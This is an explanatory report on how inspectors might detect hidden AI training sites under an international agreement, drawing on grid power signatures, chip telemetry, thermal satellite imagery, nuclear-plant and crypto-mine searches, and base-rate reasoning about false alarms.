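Grid bodies have recorded much larger events than these swings, but most are unrelated to training. When a power-line fault makes the voltage dip, a data centre may switch to batteries and backup generators to protect its computers, which abruptly removes its load from the grid. In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia removed about 1,500 MW of data-centre load this way. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that another fault removed about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, puts that loss at roughly 3,000 MW.

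Cheerla and Yogarathnam list 19 published records of how large computing loads behaved on real grids. Fourteen are responses to single faults, one is a series of such events in Texas, and one is a planned demonstration. Only three concern repeated swings. One was a resonance at 49 and 71 Hz in the power supplies of a Meta data centre. Another was a two-hour oscillation at 14.7 Hz, which the owner of a Virginia data centre traced to its battery-backup equipment. The third, Dominion's 2.5-second cycle, is the only one of the 19 records that shows a computing cycle, and it comes from the site that Dominion later called a training load.

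Sudden losses could still help in a search. Each grid fault shows how nearby customers respond, and a supposed paper mill that drops to backup power within a fraction of a second would be worth visiting. The evidence would be weak, though. Of 32 such losses of 100 MW or more in Texas since January 2023, 28 involved cryptocurrency mines and none a traditional data centre, and the largest that did not involve computers was 818 MW. A site can also react differently from one fault to the next, as when one in Virginia shed about a fifth of its load in a deep voltage dip and all of it in a slightly milder one. The backup batteries also respond the same way whether or not the computers are training.

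The July 2026 event also suggests that an outsider could learn little from the grid's frequency, which anyone can measure at a wall socket. The loss of 3,800 MW of demand raised the frequency from its normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. At that ratio, a 30 MW change would move it by less than a thousandth of a hertz. A swing that reverses every few seconds would move it even less, because the heavy turbines in power stations do not have time to speed up.

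### Other causes of a regular swing

NERC puts data centres in the same category as arc furnaces, factories and cryptocurrency mines because their power draw can change fast. An arc furnace melts scrap steel with an electric arc, which flickers and sometimes goes out as the scrap shifts. Its power can jump by tens of megawatts within seconds, but the jumps are irregular, so the variation spreads over many frequencies instead of concentrating at one. In one of Dominion's recordings, a furnace near a data centre caused this kind of disturbance for about 15 minutes. A furnace is therefore more likely to hide the regular cycle of training than to be mistaken for it.

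Power swings in the grid itself can resemble training much more closely. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies below about 2.5 Hz, the same range as training. According to Choukse and colleagues, a faulty power plant in Florida caused a swing of about 200 MW in January 2019, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. Near a data centre that does not do AI training, Dominion's sensors recorded a voltage dip about once a second, in the middle of the range that the simulated detector searches. Comparing readings from sensors at several points, as the utility did with the 2.5-second cycle, can show whether a swing comes from a particular customer.

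Even if a cycle in power use comes from a data centre, work other than training may be the cause. Scientific simulations, such as weather forecasts, often divide a problem among many processors that stop to exchange results after each step. Kimpson and colleagues name several kinds of inference that could also produce a cycle, including processing a long list of questions in bulk. On the five public recordings, their detector would have searched at the frequency of the inference jobs and well above the main frequency of the training jobs. Inference cycles matter less at a large site, where those from separate servers should mostly cancel unless something keeps the servers in step.

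The same argument rules out one signal that could be mistaken for training. The power controller on an Nvidia A100 chip produces a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz when the chip's workload varies, and Dominion's 0.4 Hz falls within that range. But each chip's controller runs independently, so across 29,000 chips those cycles would add up to about 170 times the swing of one chip, while a synchronised training cycle would add up to 29,000 times.

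If a site runs several training jobs, each has its own period, so four equal jobs would produce four cycles, each a quarter as strong as that of a single job using the whole site. An agreement might permit small training runs or the fine-tuning of finished models, whose cycles look like those of a forbidden run. Inspectors cannot tell from the period how large a model is or how many FLOP have gone into it.

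Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from how well it did. Generating the attempts is the same work as answering users, and the attempts take different lengths of time, so the power draw during this phase may look like inference. The synchronised updates come afterwards, or run at the same time on other chips. No public record seems to exist of a whole site's power draw during a large reinforcement learning run. Since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, detectors built around the older, regular cycle need testing on it.

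### Smoothing to protect the grid

Many operators now try to remove the cycle for reasons unrelated to inspection. A power swing that matches the natural frequency of a generator's shaft or a long transmission line can build up and damage equipment. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) includes guidance on reducing these oscillations. Southern Company, an American utility, limits large customers' swings to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz.

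Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the load. Software can give the chips meaningless calculations during the pauses, which slowed training by less than 5% in their tests. Newer chips can keep their power above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, this raised energy use by 10.5%, and each chip's power could still vary by about a fifth of its rating. Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute, which wastes little energy but requires extra equipment.

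Some methods of smoothing the power draw of training are already in use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the power pulses of training on a cluster that spanned a region. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software on real training jobs, and NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* presents racks with built-in smoothing. An inspector who records a flat load at a modern data centre therefore cannot rule out training there.

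Southern Company sets its limit in megawatts, not as a percentage, so a 40 MW site with a swing of 4 to 12 MW might comply with little or no smoothing, while a gigawatt site would need a lot. Ordinary grid rules may therefore remove the cycle mainly from large sites, which are the easiest to find by other means. Smoothing also leaves average power about the same or slightly higher, so it does not hide a site from a thermal satellite or a billing meter.

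### Measurements inside the site

A sensor closer to the chips avoids much of the background and some of the smoothing. If the site has batteries, for example, a meter between them and the chips would still record the cycle. So would a meter on the batteries, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

Measurements on individual chips have given the best results so far. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across all their tests, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest workloads. Kimpson and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe took 10 million readings a second, compared with 30 for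 a typical grid sensor.

These accuracies cannot be compared with the site-meter results because the workloads and the definitions of an error differ. A classifier with a 2% error rate would also make many mistakes if it checked thousands of chips every hour, although an inspector could combine repeated readings before acting. The chip's own readings reach the inspector through hardware and software that the operator controls, so the inspector has to trust the operator. The probe does not require that trust, but someone must be given access to attach it.

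## How well have such methods found hidden nuclear plants and cryptocurrency mines?

Researchers and police have already used heat and electricity records to look for plants that make nuclear weapons material and for illegal cryptocurrency mines, both of which use a lot of power. Satellites can often show whether a very large nuclear plant at a known location is running, but none of the thermal studies below discovered an unknown plant. Malaysia has counted almost 14,000 suspected mines since 2020, with help from the electricity company whose power the mines were stealing.

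### Hot roofs in Ohio

In *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) asked whether outsiders could confirm that countries had stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They mostly knew where the plants were and wanted to tell a running plant from a closed one.

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. A gaseous-diffusion plant pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and compresses it again at every stage. More than 90% of the plant's electricity becomes heat that cooling towers or a nearby river must carry away. The gas must also stay hot, typically above 70 °C, or it condenses or freezes in the equipment.

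The Portsmouth plant in Ohio typically drew about 1,000 megawatts, and its three main buildings covered about 37 hectares. Each building filled eight or nine pixels in thermal images from the Landsat-5 satellite, which had a thermal resolution of 120 metres. In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, Bernstein (2001) measured roof temperatures in two morning images. The roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the scene average on a cold, windy day in February 1991, and 18 to 22 °C warmer on a calm day in March 1994.

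Bernstein calculated that 60 °C air under the ceiling would by itself keep a roof 14 °C warmer than still outside air at 4 °C. Morning sun would add about 5 °C, and a wind of 24 kilometres an hour would take away about 14 °C. By the same calculation, only about 200 of the 2,600 watts per square metre that the plant used passed through the roof. The roofs were still easy to see because they were huge and the rooms beneath them were very hot.

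It is less certain how much of the warmth came from the machines, because Bernstein had no image of the plant when it was shut. In 1994 the operators had turned off 85% to 90% of the stages in one building, yet its roof was still almost 18 °C warmer than the surroundings. That roof was 4 °C cooler than the roof of the busiest building, whereas in 1991 it had been only 0.6 °C cooler. Turning off stages should cool the roof, but differences in emissivity or the supplier's image processing could explain much of the result, so Bernstein did not claim to have detected the change.

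Clear images were also scarce. Bernstein could use 50 of the about 200 images in the archive for 1988 to 1998, or five a year. That is enough to monitor a diffusion plant, which takes months to restart. Landsat 8 and 9 can take a dozen images during the 100-day example training run, so an inspector would get three usable ones if a quarter were clear.

### Smaller plants that Landsat missed

The results for smaller sites were much worse. The table combines Landsat-5 results that Zhang and von Hippel report with their estimates of each site's heat or electricity use.

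| Site | Heat or electricity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, United States | About 1,000 MW | Roofs clearly warm in 1991 and 1994 |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | 86 MW at full capacity | Nothing visible in February 1989 |
| Brookhaven research reactor, United States | 60 MW | No convincing signal when the reactor was running |
| Almelo centrifuge plant, Netherlands | 2 to 7 MW | No convincing signal in July 1992 |
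| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | 0.1 to 0.5 MW | No image tested; too small for Landsat |

The result for Lanzhou is ambiguous. Its building used about as much power per square metre as Portsmouth's, but it was only 60 metres wide, so it could fill at most half the width of a pixel. It may also have been idle, since China had reportedly stopped making uranium for weapons there in 1987.

The Brookhaven test is more useful because it had a control, an image from a day when the reactor was not running. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, compared it with an image from a day when the reactor was running. They found no convincing sign of the reactor's 60 MW of heat, which is more than the 30 to 45 MW of the example training run. Zhang and von Hippel expected a newer sensor with 90-metre pixels to do better. By their design figures, Landsat 8 and 9 can also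 detect a signal two to three times weaker than Landsat-5 could. A similar test on a data centre of known power would be better evidence than these specifications.

Heat was much easier to see where reactors released it into lakes. At Ozersk in Russia, Landsat-5 recorded a plume of water up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. All five of the site's plutonium-production reactors had reportedly closed by 1993, and Zhang and von Hippel attribute the later plume to reactors making tritium, another material used in nuclear weapons. An analyst who took the 1993 plume as proof of plutonium production would have been wrong.

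### Why centrifuge plants are so hard to see

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Centrifuges use 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, compared with about 2,400 for diffusion. The early plant at Almelo used only 150 to 460 watts per square metre, while an ordinary American office building uses about 70.

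Bernstein estimated that centrifuge plants generally need about a tenth of the electricity and a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity. They are harder to detect because they give off less heat and their roofs fill fewer pixels. He suggested ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognising a running plant, which limited the method to five diffusion plants worldwide. Even for those, he recommended using it to prompt or prepare inspections rather than replace them.

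A data centre that draws 10 MW in 2,000 square metres, Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, uses about 5,000 watts per square metre, twice as much as Portsmouth. But the building is no larger than a small centrifuge plant, and its operator keeps the rooms cool, so there is no 60 °C ceiling to warm the roof. The hot-roof method therefore works poorly on data centres, and an inspector has to look at the coolers instead.

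### Do efficient chips repeat the centrifuge problem?

Making a bomb takes a roughly fixed amount of enrichment. According to Zhang and von Hippel, a diffusion plant would need an average of 1.5 MW to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, the amount that international inspectors treat as significant for one weapon. Their figures for centrifuges imply that the same output would take 0.06 to 0.18 MW, about as much as 50 to 150 American households use. No thermal satellite could distinguish the heat from such a centrifuge plant from that of ordinary buildings.

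Computing also now needs less power for the same work. Newer liquid-cooled chips and 8-bit numbers would cut the example run's power draw to about 10 to 12 MW. If the energy per operation then halved every two years (an assumption for illustration), the run would need about 1 MW seven years later.

AI's total power use has still grown, because developers have used the savings to do more computing. The servers for GPT-4's 25,000 chips would have drawn about 20 MW, while Colossus 2 needed nearly 1,000 MW for computing by July 2026, though one site can host several training runs. A country that wants a few bombs has no similar reason to keep enlarging its enrichment plant.

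If a cheat has to keep up with unrestricted competitors, its site will therefore probably stay large. But under a working agreement, everyone else would stay below a fixed ceiling, and a cheat would only have to exceed it. The smallest site needed would shrink with each generation of chips, much as enrichment plants did. Better training methods would also produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so the ceiling might have to fall. Efficiency gains are therefore a serious problem for heat searches under an agreement, even though AI's total heat output is rising now.

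### A fire near Fordow

A strong heat signal near a sensitive site may have nothing to do with the work there. On 21 June 2025, during the American attack on Fordow, Iran's underground centrifuge plant, VIIRS sensors on two satellites recorded an infrared source about 3 kilometres north of the plant. The Payne Institute's *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (2025) estimates its temperature at 1,200 kelvin, or about 930 °C, and its radiated heat at 2 MW.

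The plant's cooling equipment is very unlikely to have produced the heat. At 1,200 kelvin, about 17 square metres of flame or hot metal would radiate 2 MW. Coolers 15 °C warmer than their surroundings would need about 20,000 square metres of surface to radiate 2 MW more than the ground. The Payne Institute considers the destruction of an air-defence site the most likely source. Al Jazeera's fact-checkers had identified damage to an air-defence site in satellite photographs.

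The institute describes the anomaly as a "pre-bombing event", which seems to be a mistake. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first bombs hit Fordow at 2:10 a.m. in Iran (22:40 UTC). The satellites recorded the heat after that, at 22:57 and 23:23 UTC. This matters because a fire before the attack would need a different explanation. The temperature, location and time all help to rule out the plant as the source of the heat, but a coarse thermal image labelled only "near Fordow" could have misled people.

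### Thermal images and photographs together

High-resolution thermal images have made checks of known sites more useful. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project in which analysts and students combined thermal images with ordinary satellite photographs and other public information. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating. According to the project summary, no existing software can automatically determine whether a site is making nuclear weapons.

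Human analysts are also slow. Stanford HAI estimates that one person can review about 100 square kilometres of images a day, while commercial satellites photograph millions. At that rate, one analyst working every day would need about 15 years to review images of a country the size of France.

Ordinary photographs can also show signs of heat. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded that a Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started work, because equipment beside it had been giving off steam periodically since January. Steam is a sensible sign to look for because reprocessing needs heat. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022) reports melted snow at several buildings in the Yongbyon complex, but adds that the scope of the work there "remains unknown". Dry air can remove steam, and Zhang and von Hippel thought it would be difficult to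 confirm a shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor, which is in the desert, by looking for vapour.

All these analysts began with a place that was already under suspicion or in the public record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that international inspectors look for secret nuclear sites using tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own more limited information. An earlier inspection system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, though a plant that nobody has found would not appear in that record.

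### Almost 14,000 suspected mines

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are a closer match for hidden data centres, because they too run computers day and night. Malaysia allows mining if operators pay their electricity bills and taxes, so its authorities mainly look for electricity theft. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had identified 13,827 suspected premises by late 2025, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). The utility put its losses from 2020 to August 2025 at 4.57 billion ringgit, or more than $1 billion.

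The investigators combine several kinds of evidence. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat above shops and empty houses, officers with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and residents who complain about strange noises. The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025) reports that the utility plans inspections using a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. The utility is also adding meters at local substations, whose readings it can compare with those from customers' meters.

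There seems to be no public breakdown of how many mines each method found. Peninsular Malaysia had installed 5.56 million smart meters, which send readings to the utility automatically, by 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026). The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports that these meters exposed 5,133 electricity thefts of all kinds from 2021 to 2025, with losses of 41 million ringgit. That is about 8,000 ringgit a case, compared with 330,000 for each suspected mine. Either the meters mostly caught smaller thefts, or they caught mines before the losses had built up.

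The sites were tiny compared with a large AI data centre. Police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of 25 a raid, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). If each machine drew 3 kilowatts, an average site would have drawn about 75 kilowatts. The example training run would use at least 400 times as much. At that rate, all the seized machines would have drawn about 230 MW, enough for only five to eight such runs.

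These figures also give a rough idea of how long the mines operated. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a loss of 330,000 ringgit corresponds to 660,000 kilowatt-hours, which a 75-kilowatt mine would use in about a year. The raided mines may not be typical of all the suspected ones, and some were found much sooner. In July 2026, police raided four rented premises in the state of Johor where 71 machines had been running for about a month (Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026)). But if the average is close to a year, a 100-day training run could often finish before a search of this kind found it.

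### How often was suspicion wrong?

Malaysia does not seem to publish how many premises officers inspected and cleared, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. The status of the 13,827 premises is also unclear. DW calls them suspected mining sites, whereas the Malaysian news site The Vibes, in *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss* (2025), says that investigations identified them as using electricity illegally. They outnumber the raids by more than four to one, so seized machines cannot confirm them all unless one raid often covers several premises.

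Investigators can also find the right building but blame the wrong person. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, describes landlords facing claims of hundreds of thousands of ringgit from the utility over mining in houses they had rented out. The energy minister told parliament in February 2026 that the government was looking for ways to help people who were truly innocent. An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre would have a similar problem, because the building's owner may not know what a tenant's computers are doing.

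A British case shows how a correct heat reading can lead to the wrong conclusion. In 2021 a police drone detected a strong heat signal from a unit on an industrial estate near Birmingham. The unit also had visitors at odd hours, ventilation ducts and visible wiring, so police suspected a cannabis farm, but they found a bitcoin mine running on stolen electricity. Meyer (2021), in *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm*, quotes a sergeant who believed it was the second such mine the regional force had encountered. Cannabis farms were far more common, so the guess was reasonable. One case gives no error rate, but it shows why investigators need to know how common each possible source of a signal is.

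### What the mines cannot tell an AI inspector

In Malaysia, the utility wants to find the mines and gives the police its records, which is help an international inspector may not get. Mines that steal electricity also leave a gap between the amount supplied and the amount billed. A data centre that pays for its power leaves no such gap, even if it has never declared its AI work. It is more like a legal mine, which the Malaysian authorities have much less reason to look for.

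Hidden mines can be harder to find at industrial sites, where heavy electricity use is normal. In January 2025, Thailand's Department of Special Investigation reported that a joint operation with the provincial electricity company had found bitcoin mines inside three factories in Samut Sakhon province (*DSI executed "Bitforge Operation" with PEA, busting illegal bitcoin mines*, 2025). Heat or a large electrical load would be weaker evidence of mining in a factory than in an abandoned house.

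Nobody knows how many mines the Malaysian search has missed. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that the loss figure covers only premises that officials found and inspected, so it is probably a lower bound. A rising count of discoveries doesn't show how many mines remain hidden, because the count could rise through either more mines or better searching.

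The authorities could estimate how many mines remain undiscovered if they recorded how they found each one. Suppose that meters reveal 600 mines, tips reveal 300, and 60 appear on both lists. Tips then led to 60 of the 600 metered mines, or 10%. If tips lead to 10% of all mines, the total is 300 / 0.1 = 3,000. The two methods together found 840, so about 2,160 would remain undiscovered. This assumes that the methods are independent. If mines that escape the meters also tend to attract fewer tips, the true number would be higher. The utility's database of suspected premises may already contain much of the data for such an estimate.

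## Does the astronomers' reasoning carry over to Earth?

To search for waste heat, astronomers model the signal, survey as many objects as they can, remove those with a known explanation, rank the rest by how odd they look, examine the oddest closely, and set an upper limit on what they could have missed. An inspector looking for undeclared data centres could follow the same steps. Several are easier on Earth, mainly because the inspector can visit a suspicious site. But nearly everything in the search area is technology, so ordinary sites closely resemble the target. The operator of a hidden site may also react to the search.

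### Nine axes of merit

*Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (Sheikh, 2019) offers a checklist for comparing searches that use very different methods. The third column of the table below follows Sheikh's assessment of waste heat from giant alien structures. The last column applies the same checklist to an undeclared data centre, using the evidence on satellites and cooling equipment.

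| Axis | Question | Alien megastructure | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing capability | Do the instruments exist? | Yes | Yes for checking a site, barely for searching a country |
| Cost | How much money and observing time does it take? | Very little, since the data exist | More, since it needs new, sharp images |
| Ancillary benefits | Is the search useful if it finds nothing? | Very | Somewhat, for example to grid planners |
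| Detectability | Does the signal stand out from the noise? | Strongly | Only in sharp images |
| Duration | How long does the signal last? | Perhaps longer than its builders | Months or years |
| Ambiguity | Could something else cause it? | Yes, especially dust | Yes, especially other industry |
| Extrapolation | How far is the technology beyond our own? | Very far | It already exists |
| Inevitability | Would every target give off the signal? | Yes, if any exist | Yes |
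| Information | What would a detection reveal? | Very little | Roughly the power draw |

Sheikh calls these ratings subjective and warns against adding them up into a score. Vidal and colleagues likewise note that researchers rate the same search differently and disagree about which axes matter most. The table still shows where the difficulties lie. *Project Hephaistos* counts waste heat as a good technosignature on six of the nine axes, and Sheikh's account suggests that the three weak ones are ambiguity, extrapolation and information. On Earth, extrapolation is no longer a problem, but ambiguity still is, and detectability becomes one.

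Even a city's heat is a weak signal by astronomical standards. In 2025 Sheikh and colleagues calculated how far away today's instruments could detect Earth's technology. According to the space blog Centauri Dreams, they found that planetary radar would be detectable from up to 12,000 light-years away, but city heat only from about as far as the outer planets. A satellite is far closer, but it has to distinguish a few hundred square metres of coolers from sunlit roofs.

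### Modelling the target and surveying a country

Modelling is the step that improves most on Earth. Suazo and colleagues had to consider Dyson spheres at temperatures from 100 to 1,000 K, because nobody knows how hot a real one would be. An inspector, by contrast, can measure working data centres and use them to test a search method. But the known examples are mostly large, recent and American. A method that recognises all of them might still miss a small site in an old factory, so a fair test would have to include unusual designs and sites in other countries.

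The survey is harder to reproduce for Earth. WISE scanned the whole sky with one instrument, so astronomers know roughly how faint an object it could detect in each direction. No thermal satellite has scanned the Earth's whole surface at a resolution that shows individual coolers. One satellite with HotSat-1's capacity would take more than eight years to photograph China once, so a single sweep would have only about a 3% chance of photographing a site during a 100-day training run. Sheikh notes that a persistent signal such as waste heat may need only one observation, but this would apply only to a data centre that ran for years.

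An inspector with access to electricity records could survey customers instead of land. Parshall estimates that 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average, while only about fifty industrial sites average 150 MW or more. The number of candidates therefore depends heavily on the smallest site the inspector wants to find.

### When the background is also technology

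Astronomers try to show that a signal is artificial, but on Earth that would not distinguish AI training from other human activity. Centauri Dreams quotes the astronomer Jason Wright's definition of technology as "the physical manifestations of deliberate engineering", which covers every steelworks, cold store and car park. Radio astronomers' work on interference is a closer parallel. When they studied the radio signal BLC1, they already knew that it was technological and had to find out whose it was.

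Removing known sources is easier on Earth because so many records exist. An inspector could add tax records and lists of declared data centres to the permits and company disclosures that Epoch AI uses. But documents can be wrong in a way that a star's measured distance cannot. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, counted more gas turbines at Colossus than the permits allowed. An inspector would still have to check that a site's power use fits its output.

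Subtracting known consumption can work very well if the records are good. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering parts of its network with the readings on customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two did not match. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing only 20 to 40 kW, and reports that the utility eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%. To find an undeclared data centre that pays its bills, an inspector would have to subtract the consumption that each customer's business explains, which is much harder to measure.

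This also changes how an inspector should rank the remaining sites. Astronomers look for extreme objects, such as stars with far too much infrared light. A 40 MW site is not extreme, and a list of the hottest places in a country would be mostly furnaces and power stations. An inspector would do better to rank sites by how poorly their heat or power use fits their stated purpose. A furniture warehouse that steadily draws 40 MW would then rank far above a chemical plant that draws the same amount, because that load is normal for the plant.

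### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100,000 large sites and one of them is a hidden data centre. An automatic screen flags 95% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other sites. Inspectors then apply a second, independent test to the flagged sites, which flags 90% of hidden data centres and 2% of other sites. The table gives the average number of sites left after each stage.

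| Stage | Hidden site | Ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1 | 99,999 |
| After the screen | 0.95 | 100 |
| After both tests | 0.855 | 2 |

The chance that a flagged site is the hidden one is the first number divided by the sum of the two. After the screen it is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 1%,

and after both tests it is

0.855 / (0.855 + 2) ≈ 30%.

A screen that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 ordinary sites therefore produces a list on which 99% of the entries are ordinary sites. *Life on the Edge* (2025), a paper on how to recognise inhabited planets, distinguishes the false positive rate, which describes the test, from the probability of a false positive, which also depends on how common the target is. Confusing the two is called the base rate fallacy.

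Hair (2012), in *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias*, describes an almost identical problem in radio astronomy. In his example, a million brief radio bursts include ten alien signals, and software classifies each burst with an error rate of 0.1%. A burst labeled artificial then has about a 1% chance of being an alien signal. Raising that chance above 90% requires cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million. The base rate is 1 in 100,000 in both examples, so the inspector's screen would need about the same false-alarm rate.

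The inspector can more easily visit all 101 or so flagged sites, which gives a 95% chance of finding the hidden data centre if the visits are reliable. Although a 1% chance per site is poor grounds for an accusation, it is enough to justify a visit. Choosing sites at random would take 95,000 visits to reach the same 95% chance, about three times the number of inspections that American workplace-safety inspectors carry out in a year.

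The second test reduces the list from 101 sites to about three, but it also lowers the chance that the hidden site is still on it from 95% to 86%. *Life on the Edge* accepts such a loss because there are many planets and the first goal is to find one with life. An inspector can't accept it as easily, because there may be only one hidden site. If the inspector can afford to visit every site on the list, it would be better to use the second test to decide which to visit first, then visit the rest.

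### Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate

The example assumes a known false-alarm rate, which astronomers often lack. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, examines what happens without it. If a fraction f of planets have a sign of life and a fraction C produce the same sign without life, the chance that a given planet shows it is

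1 − (1 − f)(1 − C).

If C could take any value, a high C could explain almost any number of detections. Kipping calculates that astronomers who assume nothing about C would need to examine at least about 10,000 planets to obtain strong evidence of life, which he defines as data more than ten times as likely with life as without it. A planned space telescope would examine about 25 planets.

His workaround is to compare two groups of planets that have the same C but differ in how common life should be. With 24 planets, about a quarter of the possible results would then give strong evidence. However, astronomers would have to find two such groups and justify assuming that C is the same in both.

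On Earth, inspectors can measure C directly by running the screen on sites whose purpose they already know. If the screen raised no false alarms at 3,000 ordinary sites, the rule for empty searches would let them conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a screen that combines heat, cooling equipment and electricity use.

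Existing estimates of how often constant load alone would cause a false alarm differ widely. Parshall looks for buildings that average more than 50 kW and have a typical monthly load factor above 90%. In a collection of real meter records, 6 of 796 buildings (0.8%) met both criteria. In a computer model of the whole American building stock, about 0.002% did. Among 100,000 sites, the first rate would produce about 750 false alarms and the second about two. The real records come from a convenience sample, and the model may make buildings too regular. Both cover commercial buildings, so they provide little evidence about factories.

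Inspectors could not detect one hidden site by counting, even if the rate were well measured. In the worked example, the screen would flag about 101 sites if the data centre exists and 100 if it does not, but the total would vary by chance by about ten either way. Counting can reveal a large population of hidden sites, but to find a single one, inspectors have to examine the candidates individually.

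### Why a cryptocurrency mine passes every test

The increase from 1% to 30% depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an ordinary site that passes the screen by mistake is no more likely than any other ordinary site to pass the second test. Tests for heat, cooling equipment and constant load are not independent, because a site that runs computers day and night has all three.

A cryptocurrency mine has all three features. The one in SatVu's Rockdale image has warm chillers, and its electricity record would show a large load day and night, except during any pauses when power is expensive. Once an inspector has seen one of these features, the other two add little evidence that the site is an AI data centre.

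Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, and expect that using both would narrow the list of candidates more than either alone. They are partly right, because the combination would rule out smelters and cold stores but not cryptocurrency mines. A smelter may have a constant load but no rows of chillers, and a cold store has condensers but usually draws much less power.

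*The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) describes two kinds of ambiguity that help explain the disagreement. Astronomers can be unsure whether they have detected a particular gas, and whether the gas comes from life. Similarly, a thermal image and an electricity record can together establish how much power a site draws, but not what the power is for. The Hephaistos candidates had a similar problem. Their infrared excesses at 12 and 22 micrometres looked like two pieces of evidence, but a single background galaxy could produce both.

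To see how much this matters, suppose that 40 of the 100 false alarms are mines or other computing sites, and that these pass the second test as often as a hidden AI data centre does. Then 36 of them would remain, along with about one of the other 60 sites. The chance that a given survivor is the hidden site would be

0.855 / (0.855 + 37.2) ≈ 2%,

instead of 30%. Inspectors should therefore measure the second test's false-alarm rate on sites that the screen has already flagged, since a rate measured on ordinary buildings would be much too optimistic.

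In the United States, cryptocurrency mines alone could cause more than the 100 false alarms allowed in the example. The government has identified 137 mines, and a screen that detects 95% of data centres by their heat, cooling and load would flag about 130 of them if mines look the same as data centres. Parshall avoids this problem by assuming that a treaty would require operators to declare their mines. This seems sensible because inspectors could then remove those mines from the search and check what their machines compute.

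For the remaining sites, a second test should use evidence other than power, such as chip purchases, staff or customers. An inspector could also ask to see a mine's bitcoin earnings and check that they match what its machines should produce, much as one would check a smelter's metal output.

### Following up a suspicious site

An inspector's greatest advantage over an astronomer is the ability to follow up a detection in person. Astronomers needed the James Webb Space Telescope to learn what lay behind two of the Hephaistos stars, and they cannot go there. Sheikh rates alien artefacts in our own solar system as much less ambiguous than distant waste heat because people could examine them on the spot. An inspector can likewise visit a suspected data centre to look for racks of AI chips, read the meters and ask the staff what they do.

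This advantage depends on access. If a government refuses entry, the inspector has to rely on outside evidence, as an astronomer does, and better images may not settle what the computers are for.

### Operators who react

Sheikh's workshop also considered an axis called the potential for concealment, or how well a civilisation could hide a signal if it wanted to. Sheikh left it out because it would require assuming that hiding is a fundamental motive for aliens. An operator who breaks an AI agreement has an obvious motive to hide, so an inspector has to include it.

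Deliberate concealment makes the detection rate in the worked example less certain. If a screen finds 95% of declared data centres in testing, that figure applies to operators who did nothing to avoid it. The rate for hidden sites could be much lower, and inspectors cannot measure it on sites they have not found. They could ask a separate team to try to defeat the screen, but the result would depend on that team's skill and budget.

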